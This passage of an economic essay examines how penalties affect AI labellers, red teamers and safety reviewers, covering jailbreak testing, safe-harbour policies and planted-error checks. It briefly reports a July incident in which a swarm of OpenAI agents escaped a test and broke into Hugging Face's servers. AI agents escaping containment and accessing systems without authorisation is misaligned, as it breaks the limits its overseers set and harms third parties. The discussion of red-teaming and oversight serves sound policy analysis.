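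Senior researchers have complained, though mostly about the duty to review rather than the penalties. Eric Xing, the president of the AI university MBZUAI, objected that CVPR's rule for 2026 would shut out senior academics with heavy responsibilities and collaborators from other fields, according to a forum summary by root, in *Rethinking the Peer Review Burden*. Nobody has counted how many such people stopped submitting. Moving to another conference is now less likely to help them avoid the duty, since the main ones have adopted similar rules. ACL Rolling Review does give senior researchers an easier option by letting them supervise a junior colleague who writes the review.

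This may not make reviews worse. Ramos reports that PhD students wrote the best reviews at CVPR 2025, ahead of academics and people in industry. If area chairs were rating skill, the conference could lose some professors without harm. But they may have been rating effort, and a long, careful review by a student can still miss a fault that a professor would quickly see.

The same summary contains the only figures on whether reviewing improved. The share of reviews below expectations fell from 9 to 6 per cent in the year that CVPR introduced its sanction, which is some evidence against Zhong's fear that drafted reviewers would do the minimum. But CVPR had also brought in thousands of new reviewers and raised the share it honoured as outstanding from 2 to 6 per cent, so the fall could be due to the sanction, a change in who reviewed or the added recognition. *ICLR 2025 Townhall* (root) reports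 that authors who reviewed gave slightly lower scores than other reviewers, and that most of the difference had disappeared by the final decisions. These scores give some indication of how harsh the reviewers were but don't measure their accuracy.

Compulsory reviewing is also making qualified reviewers more valuable as co-authors. About a fifth of submissions to ICLR 2026 had no author on the reviewing committee. For 2027, ICLR allows each author at most one such paper, and its chairs acknowledge that this tempts qualified people to be listed as authors of work they had no part in. A researcher who leaves the reviewer pool now gives up her added value as a co-author as well as her own chance to publish, which is another reason to expect reluctant reviewers to stay.

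The conferences could learn more from records they already keep. CVPR's file on each reviewer includes area chairs' assessments and a record of late reviews. If reviewers rated highly before 2025 stopped submitting or reviewing at a higher rate than poorly rated ones, and the gap widened after the sanctions, that would be a first sign of adverse selection.

### Referees who are free to refuse

Journal referees can turn down a request with a one-line email, so even slight reluctance should reduce how many agree. In *What Policies Increase Prosocial Behavior?*, Chetty, Saez and Sándor (2014) randomly assigned 1,500 referees at the *Journal of Public Economics* to four groups. The first had six weeks to write a report and the second had four. Referees in the third group received $100 if they met the four-week deadline. The journal told those in the fourth that it would publish how long they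 took.

The shorter deadline cut the median time by about 12 days, and the cash cut it by about eight more. Publicity had a smaller effect overall but worked especially well on tenured professors, who responded less to deadlines and money. Paying referees didn't reduce their goodwill. Once the payments stopped, those who had received them were no slower than those who had only ever had the four-week deadline.

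None of this had much effect on how many referees agreed to review, on the quality of their reports, or on how quickly they reviewed for other journals. The publicity group is the most relevant because a public record of slowness is a mild penalty for neglect. If that penalty had put off many of the best referees, fewer referees should have agreed to review and the reports should have been worse. A small shift from good referees to weaker ones could still have gone undetected.

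Any referee could protect her reputation from this threat by submitting her reports promptly. If the journal had instead threatened to publish how often each referee had recommended a paper that turned out to be wrong, meeting a deadline would not have protected her, and the referees who take on the most difficult papers would have had the most to fear.

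## What AI labellers, red teamers and safety reviewers risk today

A slow or careless journal referee risks some embarrassment, but people who check AI systems can lose much more. A labeller can lose months of pay, a red teamer the account she needs for her tests, and a safety reviewer her job. Many of these penalties have little to do with whether the person judged correctly.

### How vendors penalise labellers

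Much of the work goes through vendors such as Telus and Scale AI, which hire labellers for the big AI developers, often as part-timers or contractors, and score their work. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025), by the advocacy group TechEquity and AWU-CWA, a union of workers at Google's parent company, describes this work in the United States in detail, based on a survey of 160 people and 15 longer interviews. The organisers advertised the survey on social media and through workers' networks, so people with grievances were probably more likely to answer, and its percentages are only a rough guide to the industry.

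Vendors had suspended 31 per cent of those surveyed, and 88 per cent of those suspended went unpaid during the suspension. Automated systems often flag the workers. One former worker at Outlier, an AI-training platform, logged in to find a suspension for violating community guidelines, and the support team sent what looked like a template reply. Three months later a friendly manager got the suspension lifted, and the worker concluded that an automated flag had been the only basis for it. If so, it was a false sanction, and a worker without a friendly manager might not have been reinstated.

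Telus scores its raters every week on quality-control tasks. Elsewhere, other labellers mark the work, and they may know less than the person who did it. A business expert at Outlier described being marked down by a non-expert reviewer and then having to appeal. Managers often preferred not to deal with appeals and advised people to raise their average by doing more tasks. Only 14 per cent of those surveyed thought their employer had made the standards completely clear.

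Labellers can also take the blame for a machine's mistakes. A technical writer at the contractor Accenture said that writers there had to search old versions of a text to prove that the client's AI tool had introduced an error.

Time limits lead workers to avoid tasks. Of those surveyed, 69 per cent had a target time for each task, and more than half of these said it was often too short to do the work accurately. More than 60 per cent at least occasionally skipped tasks or passed them on for this reason. Google used to encourage its raters to skip any AI answer that needed expertise they lacked, but in late 2024 it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood.

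Skilled labellers don't always get the harder cases either. One worker with a PhD said the vendor had recruited experts in particular areas of biology but had given them the same work as people without advanced degrees, except for one task. That wastes their skill, but it also means their records won't look worse because they were given harder cases.

The threat of removal shouldn't by itself make a labeller quit, because she would lose the same job by quitting. But it can stop people from starting if they have to put in unpaid time first. In the survey, 53 per cent were not paid for taking tests to qualify for work. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, based on more than 50 interviews, reports that Outlier's contractors are mostly not paid for training and meetings.

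Suppose a project pays $20 an hour after ten unpaid hours of training. Someone who could earn $18 an hour elsewhere gives up $180 during training and then earns $2 an hour more, so she needs 90 paid hours to break even. Someone who could earn only $12 elsewhere gives up $120, then earns $8 an hour more and breaks even after 15 hours. If the vendor tends to remove people after about 50 hours, however well they work, only the second person should sign up. This is adverse selection if better labellers can earn more elsewhere than other labellers can, which was hardly true of the typists de Quidt studied.

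### Generalists and specialists

Generalist labellers seem to have poor alternatives. Those in the American survey earned a median of $15 an hour. In *AI Companies Are Treating Their Workers Like Human Garbage*, Wilkins reports that Mercor, a company that recruits people to train AI models, ended a project for Meta that paid $21 an hour, then offered the labellers almost identical work at $16. The original project had used about 5,000 labellers at its peak. One worker who accepted said people had wanted to boycott the new project but couldn't afford to. If labellers will put up with a 24 per cent pay cut, a small fine probably won't drive them out. But nobody has published how many refused the offer, or whether they were the better labellers.

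Confidentiality agreements make it harder for labellers to leave, because they can't describe their experience in detail to another employer. The agreements also make it harder to fight a sanction. The German development agency GIZ (2026) found in a study of South Asia, Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa that these agreements routinely stop data workers from reporting harm or seeking recourse.

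Specialists earn far more than generalists. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports rates of $150 an hour or more for people such as programmers, lawyers and investment bankers, and Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) reports a top rate of $1,000. But high pay doesn't mean that specialists will tolerate bigger penalties, because that depends on how much more they earn than they would in their next-best job. A lawyer who earns $150 an hour rating contracts drafted by an AI system and could earn $145 practising law has a surplus of $5. A generalist who earns $21 and whose next-best job pays $15 has a surplus of $6.

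Some skilled specialists have few other job options. Bianet describes professionals who have lost their jobs and recent graduates with advanced degrees who can't find work. An unfair scoring system would probably drive out a practising lawyer before an unemployed one, who may be just as good at reading contracts. The vendor would then lose people without losing much skill, at least until the job market improved.

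### Firing contractors for using AI

Cox (2026) reported in September, in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, that contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for having AI do the work. Some of OpenAI's projects use more than ten thousand contractors. One contractor said that using AI was "pretty much the one thing" that got people removed quickly. Two of the three contractors Cox interviewed about these projects had worked for Mercor. The company told him that its contracts strictly prohibit the use of language models and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one.

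These firings, like the paper rejections at ICML, punish rule-breaking. OpenAI pays for human judgement, and a contractor who pastes in a chatbot's answer hasn't supplied any, even if the answer is right. An honest contractor can't break the rule by misjudging a difficult case, so the rule itself gives skilled people no reason to leave.

OpenAI and ICML establish guilt differently. ICML planted hidden phrases that an honest reviewer would almost never produce by chance. An internal document that Cox obtained tells OpenAI's contractors not to use detection software, because it is unreliable, and to judge the overall pattern of a person's work instead. Signs of AI use include repetitive words, certain punctuation and finishing very quickly. The document also tells reviewers not to explain their suspicions, because doing so would help cheats hide, but without an explanation an innocent person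 will find it hard to answer the charge.

Suppose a project has 10,000 contractors and 5 per cent of them use AI. If reviewers catch 80 per cent of those 500 people and wrongly accuse 2 per cent of the rest, they will remove 400 contractors who used AI and 190 who didn't, so almost a third of those removed will be innocent. Mercor's real error rate isn't public, and at least one of the contractors who spoke to Cox admitted using AI. But an expert who works fast and writes polished prose could look more suspicious than a slower, clumsier colleague.

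The rule also misses some of the worst work. Another contractor, who had trained models for several companies, told Cox about choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one. Someone who does this without a chatbot leaves none of the signs reviewers look for.

### Red teamers who have to break the rules

Vendors pay some red teamers by results. A former Outlier worker told the American survey's organisers about a project that gave people two hours to make a model misbehave and paid nothing if they failed. If success earned $60, a tester who succeeded 80 per cent of the time would make $24 an hour on average, and one who succeeded 40 per cent of the time would make $12, so the better tester would earn more. But if the vendor gave the better tester a much tougher model and she broke it only 30 per cent of the time, she would make $9 an hour, less than the weaker tester.

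If a good tester attacks a model for two hours and it holds up, she is right to conclude that it resisted those attacks. Under the contract, this finding is worth nothing, so penalising her for it is a false sanction. The penalty also encourages testers to report trivial faults as serious ones.

Outside testers, who choose their own targets, risk losing their accounts. AI companies' terms of service generally forbid users to get harmful answers out of a model, which a red teamer may need to try. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that these terms, written to stop misuse, also let companies close a researcher's account without justification or appeal. They report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney have suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, for example, repeatedly suspended an artist investigating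 whether its image generator copied existing work. Losing accounts without refunds can quickly cost a researcher hundreds of dollars.

A company could also sue. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an American anti-hacking law, allows civil lawsuits over unauthorised access to computers. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows lawsuits against people who get round technical locks on copyrighted work. It isn't settled how these laws apply to someone who tricks a chatbot with words. But companies have used the anti-hacking law against security researchers, and OpenAI argued in its dispute with the *New York Times* that the newspaper's research on OpenAI's model amounted to hacking.

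These sanctions are unusual because skill can make them more frequent. Suppose two testers each try 200 forbidden prompts. The expert gets 60 harmful answers and the novice gets 10, and the company's monitoring picks up 5 per cent of such answers. The expert can expect three warnings and the novice half a warning. In the break-even formula, the expected number of sanctions now rises with ability. (If the monitoring reacted to every forbidden prompt, successful or not, the two would be equally at risk.)

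Testers who stay in the field can protect themselves by choosing easier targets. Longpre and colleagues report that researchers have an incentive to study milder attacks, such as testing text instead of more provocative images. Much outside testing was concentrated on Meta's Llama models, partly because researchers could download them and attack them on their own computers without the risk of losing an account. This task avoidance could leave the most widely used closed systems with less scrutiny than they need. The evidence comes from informal discussions among researchers who already did this work, so it leaves out anyone the risk had deterred entirely and may understate the problem.

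### Which companies protect outside testers

Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, companies would not sue people who test in good faith and follow rules on disclosing what they find. Under a technical safe harbour, companies would not suspend those people's accounts. Either universities or other independent bodies would vet researchers in advance, or researchers would get a fair appeal afterwards. Anyone who used research as a cover for misuse would lose the protection.

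*Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, Stanford HAI's policy brief on the paper, reports that none of the seven developers examined offered comprehensive protection in 2024. OpenAI had moved furthest. After seeing an early draft, it extended its safe harbour to some research on model safety, and in a July 2024 copy of its rules for outside testers it promises protection for "model issues research".

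In its May 2026 policy, Anthropic promises not to take legal action over good-faith security research, but it alone decides what counts as good faith. Longpre and colleagues had objected to that condition two years earlier.

In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay outsiders for finding flaws, announced the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a standard promise that any AI company could adopt (HackerOne, 2026). A company that adopts it agrees not to sue over good-faith research on its systems, including research that gets round technical protections, and exempts such research from any terms of service that would interfere with it.

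| Policy | What it promises | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | Legal protection for research on models' behaviour | Applies only to research that follows OpenAI's rules |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | No legal action over good-faith security research | Jailbreaks are outside the programme |
| HackerOne statement, 2026 | No legal action, and an exemption from restrictive terms | No explicit promise about suspended accounts |

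A tester who finds a jailbreak (a prompt or method that gets a model past its safeguards) in an Anthropic model can email the company about it, but the programme that contains the legal promise doesn't cover jailbreaks. HackerOne's wording is the broadest in the table. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* explains that adopters can display a banner on their HackerOne profile, but there seems to be no public list of adopters, so it is hard to say how many testers the wording protects. It binds only the companies that adopt it, and no company can promise that prosecutors won't bring charges. The US Justice Department said in 2022 that it would not charge people for good-faith security research, but HackerOne's chief legal officer told CyberScoop that this doesn't necessarily cover all research on AI.

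Testers can reduce the risk by joining a company's own programme, though they give up some freedom. Anthropic takes applications for its model safety bounty and requires participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a public safety bounty for problems such as attacks that hijack an AI agent, which must work at least half the time to qualify. The programme excludes jailbreaks, but OpenAI sometimes runs private contests for them. It has raised the top reward in its contest on biological risks from $25,000 to $50,000.

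These contests may attract skilled testers who might otherwise stay away. But a prize that large probably goes to very few people. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* reports that OpenAI's public safety programme had rewarded only six findings, with recent payments averaging $250. The private contests also ask for relevant experience, so a talented newcomer may have no protected way to test. An academic who needs to publish may prefer to test without protection if that lets her write about the results.

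### The three dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, the company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, but gave few details.

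The researchers disagree. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with the evaluator METR. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate a July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Korbak replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three wrote that Balesni had carefully removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. They also feared that how the company had communicated about the dismissals would discourage colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

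Neither side claims the researchers misjudged a risk. If OpenAI is right, it punished them for breaking rules on sensitive information, and its other researchers can avoid punishment by following those rules. The researchers' account is that OpenAI punished them for doing their job. The public evidence doesn't settle which account is correct, and both could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while raising a legitimate concern.

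The effect of the dismissals on who stays depends on why colleagues believe they happened. Suppose a colleague who often talks to outside evaluators thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI dismissed the three for being too open. She has reason to say less or look for another job, even though she thinks the company's account is probably true. A colleague who never talks to evaluators has much less to worry about. There are no published figures on who has left OpenAI's safety teams since October, or on how good they were.

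### Missing a danger and raising one

An employer can penalise a safety reviewer for clearing a system that later does harm, or for warning about a system the employer wants to release. The two penalties might look the same in a list of dismissals, but they have opposite effects on who stays.

Suppose an expert and a novice each review 100 systems a year, of which ten have a serious fault. The expert finds nine of the faults and the novice finds four. Each missed fault has a 5 per cent chance of being discovered and bringing a sanction, and each correct warning has a 10 per cent chance of angering someone who can retaliate.

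| What the employer punishes | Novice's expected sanctions a year | Expert's expected sanctions a year |
|---|---|---|
| Missed dangers | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Correct warnings | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Both | 0.70 | 0.95 |

An employer that punishes only missed dangers sanctions the novice six times as often as the expert, so the expert should leave first only if her surplus is less than a sixth of his. An employer that punishes warnings sanctions the expert more than twice as often as the novice, because she finds more to warn about. She would then leave first even if they had the same outside option. This is close to Dal Bó and colleagues' model of threats against officials, except that here more able people are threatened more often.

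In practice, employers may well be more likely to punish warnings than misses. A warning delays a release immediately, and everyone knows who gave it. A missed danger may never cause harm, or may do so only years later, after several people have approved the system. There seems to be no public case of an AI company dismissing a reviewer for clearing a model that turned out to be dangerous. If such cases are as rare as they appear, the usual worry about harsh penalties for honest mistakes doesn't yet apply to this job.

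### Outside assessors with inside access

Outside evaluators have some protection because the company they assess doesn't employ them, but they need its permission to see anything important. Neely (2026), in *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)*, describes how Anthropic gave six METR staff access to its offices, computers and internal tools in October 2026. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions, but only in categories set in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Neely points out that Anthropic still decides what falls into those categories.

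OpenAI has also promised to let outside safety monitors into the company. ABC News reports that the three researchers OpenAI dismissed urged it to keep that promise.

Anthropic's terms prevent it from punishing a critical reviewer by suppressing her findings, but they don't stop a company from choosing a friendlier evaluator next time. Losing the work would penalise the reviewer's whole organisation, and its managers might respond by avoiding the most contentious questions or assigning someone more tactful. METR has some protection because it has worked with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so losing one wouldn't end its work. A small firm with a single client would be far more exposed.

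An assessor's rights also don't protect the employees who talk to her. METR published its report on the Hugging Face incident in August, and Korbak, who had been one of METR's contacts at OpenAI, lost his job within weeks. Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, an employee now has reason to check every message to an evaluator with a lawyer. An outside assessor who is skilled and completely free to publish can therefore still learn less than she needs to.

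Evaluators seem to divide hard cases by expertise. For example, SecureBio, a specialist organisation, reviews the biological threats section of Anthropic's risk reports. This makes good use of skill, but it also gives experts the questions on which a mistake would be worst and the right answer is hardest to prove.

### Whether the reviewer or the company is liable

The law on AI oversight mostly puts duties on organisations. Article 26(2) of the EU's AI Act, for example, doesn't make an employee assigned to oversight answerable for every error she misses. The current debate about tougher rules also focuses on companies. *Strict liability is gaining traction* (Kahn, 2026) describes growing interest in strict liability, which would make AI companies pay for harm even if nobody could prove they had been careless.

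A reviewer can still suffer when her employer is liable. A company that has just paid for an accident may dismiss the person who approved the system, whether or not she was at fault. It may also pay more for good reviewers, because reviewers' mistakes have become more expensive. Company liability could therefore raise both *P* and *w* in the formula, so its net effect on who stays is uncertain.

Individuals remain liable under older laws that are not specific to AI. A doctor who passes on a chatbot's bad advice can face a malpractice claim, just as she could for her own bad advice. An outside red teamer can be sued personally over how she gained access to a system, though not for reaching the wrong conclusion about it. It is less clear whether an employed safety reviewer would be personally liable for carelessly clearing a dangerous model. That would probably depend on the country and on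 whether she owed a duty to the people harmed.

### How far the older evidence applies

The fourth premise, that overseeing AI is enough like these older fields, holds best for generalist labellers. Their work is similar to crowdwork and sometimes is crowdwork, since the American survey included people from Mechanical Turk. But the crowdwork evidence gives little support to the claim that penalties drive away the best workers. De Quidt found no sign that penalties put off the more accurate typists. Generalist labellers with poor job alternatives probably resemble those typists, although they face more arbitrary sanctions than anyone in his experiment did.

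Specialist raters are more like Wikipedia editors and Community Notes writers, because people who know less may decide that they are wrong. Unlike those volunteers, they often have well-paid alternatives that depend on their skill. Penalties for honest mistakes seem more likely to drive out the best people first in this role than in any other AI oversight role. The only evidence that this happens is anecdotal, such as the business expert's account, and it is unclear from that account whether the lost marks were the reason for leaving Outlier.

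Outside red teamers are more like officials who face threats for doing their job than like doctors or crowdworkers. Companies don't suspend red teamers for being wrong, so it makes little sense to ask whether penalties for error deter them. The comparison with officials supports a related worry, that rules against misuse deter the people who are best at finding dangerous faults, but the main evidence for this is Longpre and colleagues' informal discussions.

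No published study seems to have measured the skill of people who leave any of these jobs. In the American survey, labellers had been with their current employer for a median of one year, which shows that many are new but not whether the best ones leave. Vendors could find out, because they measure accuracy with quality-control tasks before any suspension and know which suspensions they later reversed as mistakes. They could compare workers they had wrongly suspended with equally accurate workers they hadn't suspended, and check whether the difference in how many later left was larger among the most accurate workers.

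The same method wouldn't work for safety reviewers, because there are too few of them and nobody has a set of correct answers to check their judgements against. The Indian directors are probably the nearest comparison, since they also watched powerful managers and had reputations to protect, but a law threatened them with personal liability that most AI reviewers don't seem to face. Only three dismissals are known, so even a complete record of who left OpenAI afterwards would be hard to interpret. Researchers would probably learn more by interviewing people who left and people who turned down jobs there, as long as confidentiality agreements allowed them to answer.

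## Designing sanctions that keep skilled overseers

Abolishing penalties would stop them from driving out the best reviewers, but some reviewers might then stop checking. People already pay less attention when a machine seems reliable. In Dell'Acqua's field experiment, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, 181 professional recruiters reviewed nearly 8,000 CVs with help from AI. According to a summary by Harvard D3, those who had the lower-quality AI were less likely to pick its recommended candidate automatically. Well-designed sanctions therefore have to keep reviewers attentive without driving away the skilled ones.

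### Why attention costs more as AI improves

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School found that the more reliable an AI system becomes, the more an employer has to pay someone to check it properly. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves a more general version of this result.

Suppose an AI system gets a fraction *p* of its outputs wrong. A reviewer who approves everything unread is right 1 − *p* of the time. If she checks, which costs her *c* in time and effort, she catches a fraction *k* of the errors and is right 1 − *p*(1 − *k*) of the time. Checking therefore makes each output only *pk* more likely to be right. If her employer pays a bonus *B* for each correct output, she gains *pkB* on average by checking, so she checks only if

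*B ≥ c / (pk)*

In the table, an overseer reviews 1,000 outputs a month, and checking costs her $1 per output and catches 80 per cent of errors. Each time the AI's error rate halves, the bonus for each error she catches has to double to cover her cost of checking. A fine of the same size for each error she misses would give her the same reason to check.

| AI error rate | Bonus or fine needed | Bonuses per month | Fines per month for missed errors | Extra fines if the employer rejects one correct output in 1,000 |
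|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $12.50 | $12,250 | $250 | $12 |
| 1% | $125 | $124,750 | $250 | $125 |
| 0.1% | $1,250 | $1,249,750 | $250 | $1,250 |

Bonuses become very expensive because a careful reviewer earns one for nearly every output, including those the AI would have got right without her. Fines look much cheaper. She pays $250 a month in every row, because the errors she misses become rarer as the fine grows. If the employer pays a flat $1.50 per output, she has $500 left after the cost of her effort, which fines reduce to $250.

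Yin and colleagues exclude fines like these by assuming that payments can't fall below zero. As Fahn, Li and Sun (2026) explain in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, an employer that can't charge a worker for failure has to motivate her with extra pay, and she keeps some of that as a surplus. Colliard and Zhao (2025) find in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers* that better AI can increase this surplus, because a worker who makes no effort then succeeds more often. An employer that switches from bonuses to fines saves money largely by taking the surplus away, but in the break-even formula the surplus keeps people with good alternatives in the job.

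The last column of the table shows a more serious problem with fines. When the AI's error rate falls from 10 to 0.1 per cent, real errors become a hundred times rarer, but false findings against the reviewer may be as common as before, and each one now costs her a hundred times as much. A single false finding a month then costs her $1,250, far more than the $250 she had left. She should then leave if she has anything better to do, and the people with the best alternatives will leave first. So an employer that relies on fines must become better at recognising errors as its AI improves.

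Fines can also affect skilled and unskilled reviewers differently. At an AI error rate of 1 per cent, a fine of $140 is enough to make an expert who catches 90 per cent of errors check everything. Facing the same fine, a novice who catches 60 per cent would do better to approve everything unread and pay the fines. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) finds a similar effect in a fuller model, where a small difference in the ability to check can decide whether someone checks at all. It also finds that changing workers' incentives doesn't always move the employer's results in one direction.

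Yin and colleagues prove that no payment rule based only on accuracy fully avoids the paradox, but some rules slow it considerably. Suppose the employer pays one large bonus for a month with no errors. At an AI error rate of 0.1 per cent, motivating our reviewer then costs about $1.80 per output instead of $1,250. At 0.01 per cent, the cost rises to about $13. But at the 0.1 per cent rate, even a careful reviewer would lose the whole bonus in about 18 per cent of months.

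Employers may also give up on careful review. Bastani and Cachon expect them to delay the AI, rely on it without review, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people alert, according to Knowledge at Wharton. In Fahn and colleagues' model, a firm may redesign the job so that it needs little effort and pay just enough to fill it. A cheaper remedy is to make checking easier, as Cachon recommends in the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*. If better software halves the time a check takes, it also halves every bonus or fine in the table.

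Giving overseers more authority might help too. The economist Susan Athey suggests in Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn’t Necessarily the Best AI* that employers may sometimes do better to leave a decision to a human, even if the AI would decide better, because people pay more attention when they are in charge.

### Experiments with fines and bonuses

Laboratory experiments have produced conflicting results on whether fines or bonuses work better. Nottingham School of Economics' *Bankers, beware* describes a study in which more than 100 volunteers played employers and workers. In each round, the worker chose high or low effort while the employer decided whether to inspect. Harsher fines for low effort almost halved shirking, but workers earned less than they did without fines. Bonuses did not reduce shirking, because employers inspected less often when an inspection might require them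 to pay a bonus. The published version, *Encouraging compliance* (2014), also concludes that fines deter people from breaking the rules.

The same researchers later got the opposite result in a repeated game. In *Discretionary sanctions and rewards in the repeated inspection game* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2015), employers could reward or punish a worker whether or not they had inspected. Rewards worked better, and employers who had both options relied mainly on rewards. This setup is closer to a lasting job, where a manager and a reviewer deal with each other every week. But all these experiments measured effort, so they are evidence about incentives but don't show who would stay in the job.

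### Planting known errors

As a remedy, Yin and colleagues propose planting outputs that the employer knows are wrong and paying a bonus for each one the reviewer catches. Suppose 5 per cent of our reviewer's outputs contain planted errors, and she catches 80 per cent of them. A bonus of $25 per catch is just enough to make checking worthwhile. The bonuses cost the employer an average of $1 per output however accurate the AI is, because the number of planted errors doesn't depend on the AI.

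The bonus also favours skilled overseers. With 50 planted errors a month, an expert who catches 90 per cent earns $1,125, while a novice who catches 60 per cent earns $750, which is less than the $1,000 his effort costs him. In the break-even formula, planted errors raise *w* more for skilled people. They also keep false sanctions (*f*) close to zero, because the employer knows the right answers.

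Reviewers may learn to recognise planted errors and check nothing else. Yin and colleagues' best answer is to reuse real AI mistakes that someone has already corrected, since these look like any other output. Errors written for the purpose are easier to produce but may look unnatural. Both test only for the kinds of fault the employer already knows about. Yin and colleagues tested planted errors with simulated reviewers who were all equally able, so nobody yet knows how much they would help to keep skilled people.

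### Saying what counts as an error

Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2024), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, tested whether clearer instructions or a bonus would improve accuracy more. They asked 307 online workers to judge whether the building entrances in 100 photographs were barrier-free for wheelchair users. They randomly assigned workers to receive detailed rules, such as that a ramp must have a handrail, incomplete rules, or only the general standard that a wheelchair user must be able to enter without help. Within each group, some workers could earn a £3 bonus on top of their £4.50 pay if at least eight of ten randomly chosen answers were correct.

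| Condition | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Detailed rules | 85.6% |
| Incomplete rules | 76.8% |
| General standard | 74.9% |
| Bonus, all instructions combined | 80.1% |
| No bonus, all instructions combined | 78.2% |

Clear rules therefore helped much more than money, which can't do much for people who don't know what their employer wants. The bonus made a statistically significant difference only among workers with detailed rules, who averaged 86.7 per cent with it (the abstract gives 87.5 per cent).

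Some of the gain from rules was almost guaranteed, because the researchers had used the detailed rules to decide which answers were correct. A worker given only the general standard might reasonably accept a ramp without a handrail and be marked wrong. Real employers often create the same problem by judging people against a standard they haven't explained. At the average accuracies in the table, a worker with detailed rules would miss the bonus about 16 per cent of the time, and one with the general standard about 48 per cent. Many of those extra missed bonuses are like false sanctions. Clear rules reduce *f*, and they may help experts most, because experts are more likely to have a defensible view of their own.

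The experiment offered a reward for a single short task, so it can't show whether clearer rules keep people in a job. Workers who had the rules also took about 15 per cent longer per image than those with the general standard. Rules can be wrong, too. If a client's rules for medical answers are out of date, a doctor who follows current evidence will break them.

### Choosing which mistakes to penalise

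**An employer can penalise neglect and leave honest errors unpunished**, as most machine-learning conferences do. The error rate *e* in the formula is then replaced by a rate of neglect, which a diligent person can keep near zero whatever her skill. A reviewer who approved an output unread can still claim that she read it and made a mistake, but planted errors make this excuse less convincing. Suppose an employer plants 20 errors over a few months. An honest novice who catches 60 per cent of the errors she reads has about a one in 20,000 chance of catching three or fewer. Someone equally able who reads only a quarter of the outputs has about a 65 per cent chance.

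This design does nothing about people who try hard but judge badly. An employer still has to train them, move them to easier work or eventually let them go.

**Difficulty.** Adjusting for difficulty changes *e* from a raw error rate to a comparison with what others would get wrong on the same cases. This adjustment can fail. In surgery, risk adjustment left out things that surgeons could see, and many surgeons distrusted it. Yin and colleagues suggest using the AI's own confidence to estimate difficulty, but that would misjudge the cases where the AI is confidently wrong, which may be the most important ones to catch. It is safer to compare reviewers on the same planted errors or to assign cases at random. Random assignment wastes experts on easy cases, though, so an employer should use it for only a small sample.

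Letting reviewers appeal to a second expert reduces *f*. In the earlier example of three reviewers, when the employer penalised 2 per cent of correct judgements, the expert reviewer's break-even penalty fell to 51 and she was the first to leave. If a second expert overturns 90 per cent of false findings and mistakenly overturns 10 per cent of true ones, her break-even penalty rises to 137, and the novice leaves first, at 85.

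The calculation assumes that the second expert judges independently. But a close colleague may protect a friend, and someone trained in the same school may have the same blind spot. Labellers and Wikipedia newcomers have complained about unanswered appeals, which suggests that people want this protection. There seems to be no study of whether it keeps skilled overseers.

Waiting for several errors before acting also protects skilled reviewers. In the same example without false sanctions, the employer catches an average of five errors a month by the novice and one by the expert. If it acts only after three errors in a month, it will sanction the novice in about 88 per cent of months and the expert in about 8 per cent. The novice is then 11 times as likely to be sanctioned as the expert, instead of five times. Studdert's finding that repeated malpractice payments are much more informative about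 a doctor than a single one also supports this approach.

A rule that penalises only a pattern of mistakes lets careless people make a few without penalty, and it may act too late if one missed danger could be a disaster. It also fails if it counts an expert's correct but unpopular judgements on one subject as a pattern of mistakes.

### Paying for hard cases and forgiving reported mistakes

Extra pay for hard cases raises *w* for the people who take them, and a well-chosen amount attracts only people who are good at hard cases. In the earlier example of two reviewers, taking a hard case instead of an easy one cost the expert an extra $5.50 in expected penalties and the novice an extra $18. With a premium of $10 per hard case, the expert gains $4.50 by taking the hard case and the novice loses $8. An overconfident novice might still volunteer, and anyone may start describing easy cases as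 hard.

The theory behind planted errors doesn't always support a premium. In one of Yin and colleagues' worked examples, the best bonus is the same for every task, and the employer asks for human judgement more often where the AI's predictions are poor. But the example is designed to get the most accurate statistics from a fixed budget, and it doesn't include reviewers who could refuse hard tasks.

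Aviation offers a way to treat people who report their own mistakes. The American aviation regulator, the FAA, invites pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others to report safety problems to NASA, which acts as a third party (FAA, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program*, 2021). Under an earlier version of the rules, according to the law firm Shackelford, if a pilot reported an incident within ten days, the regulator could waive the penalty but still record that the pilot had broken a rule.

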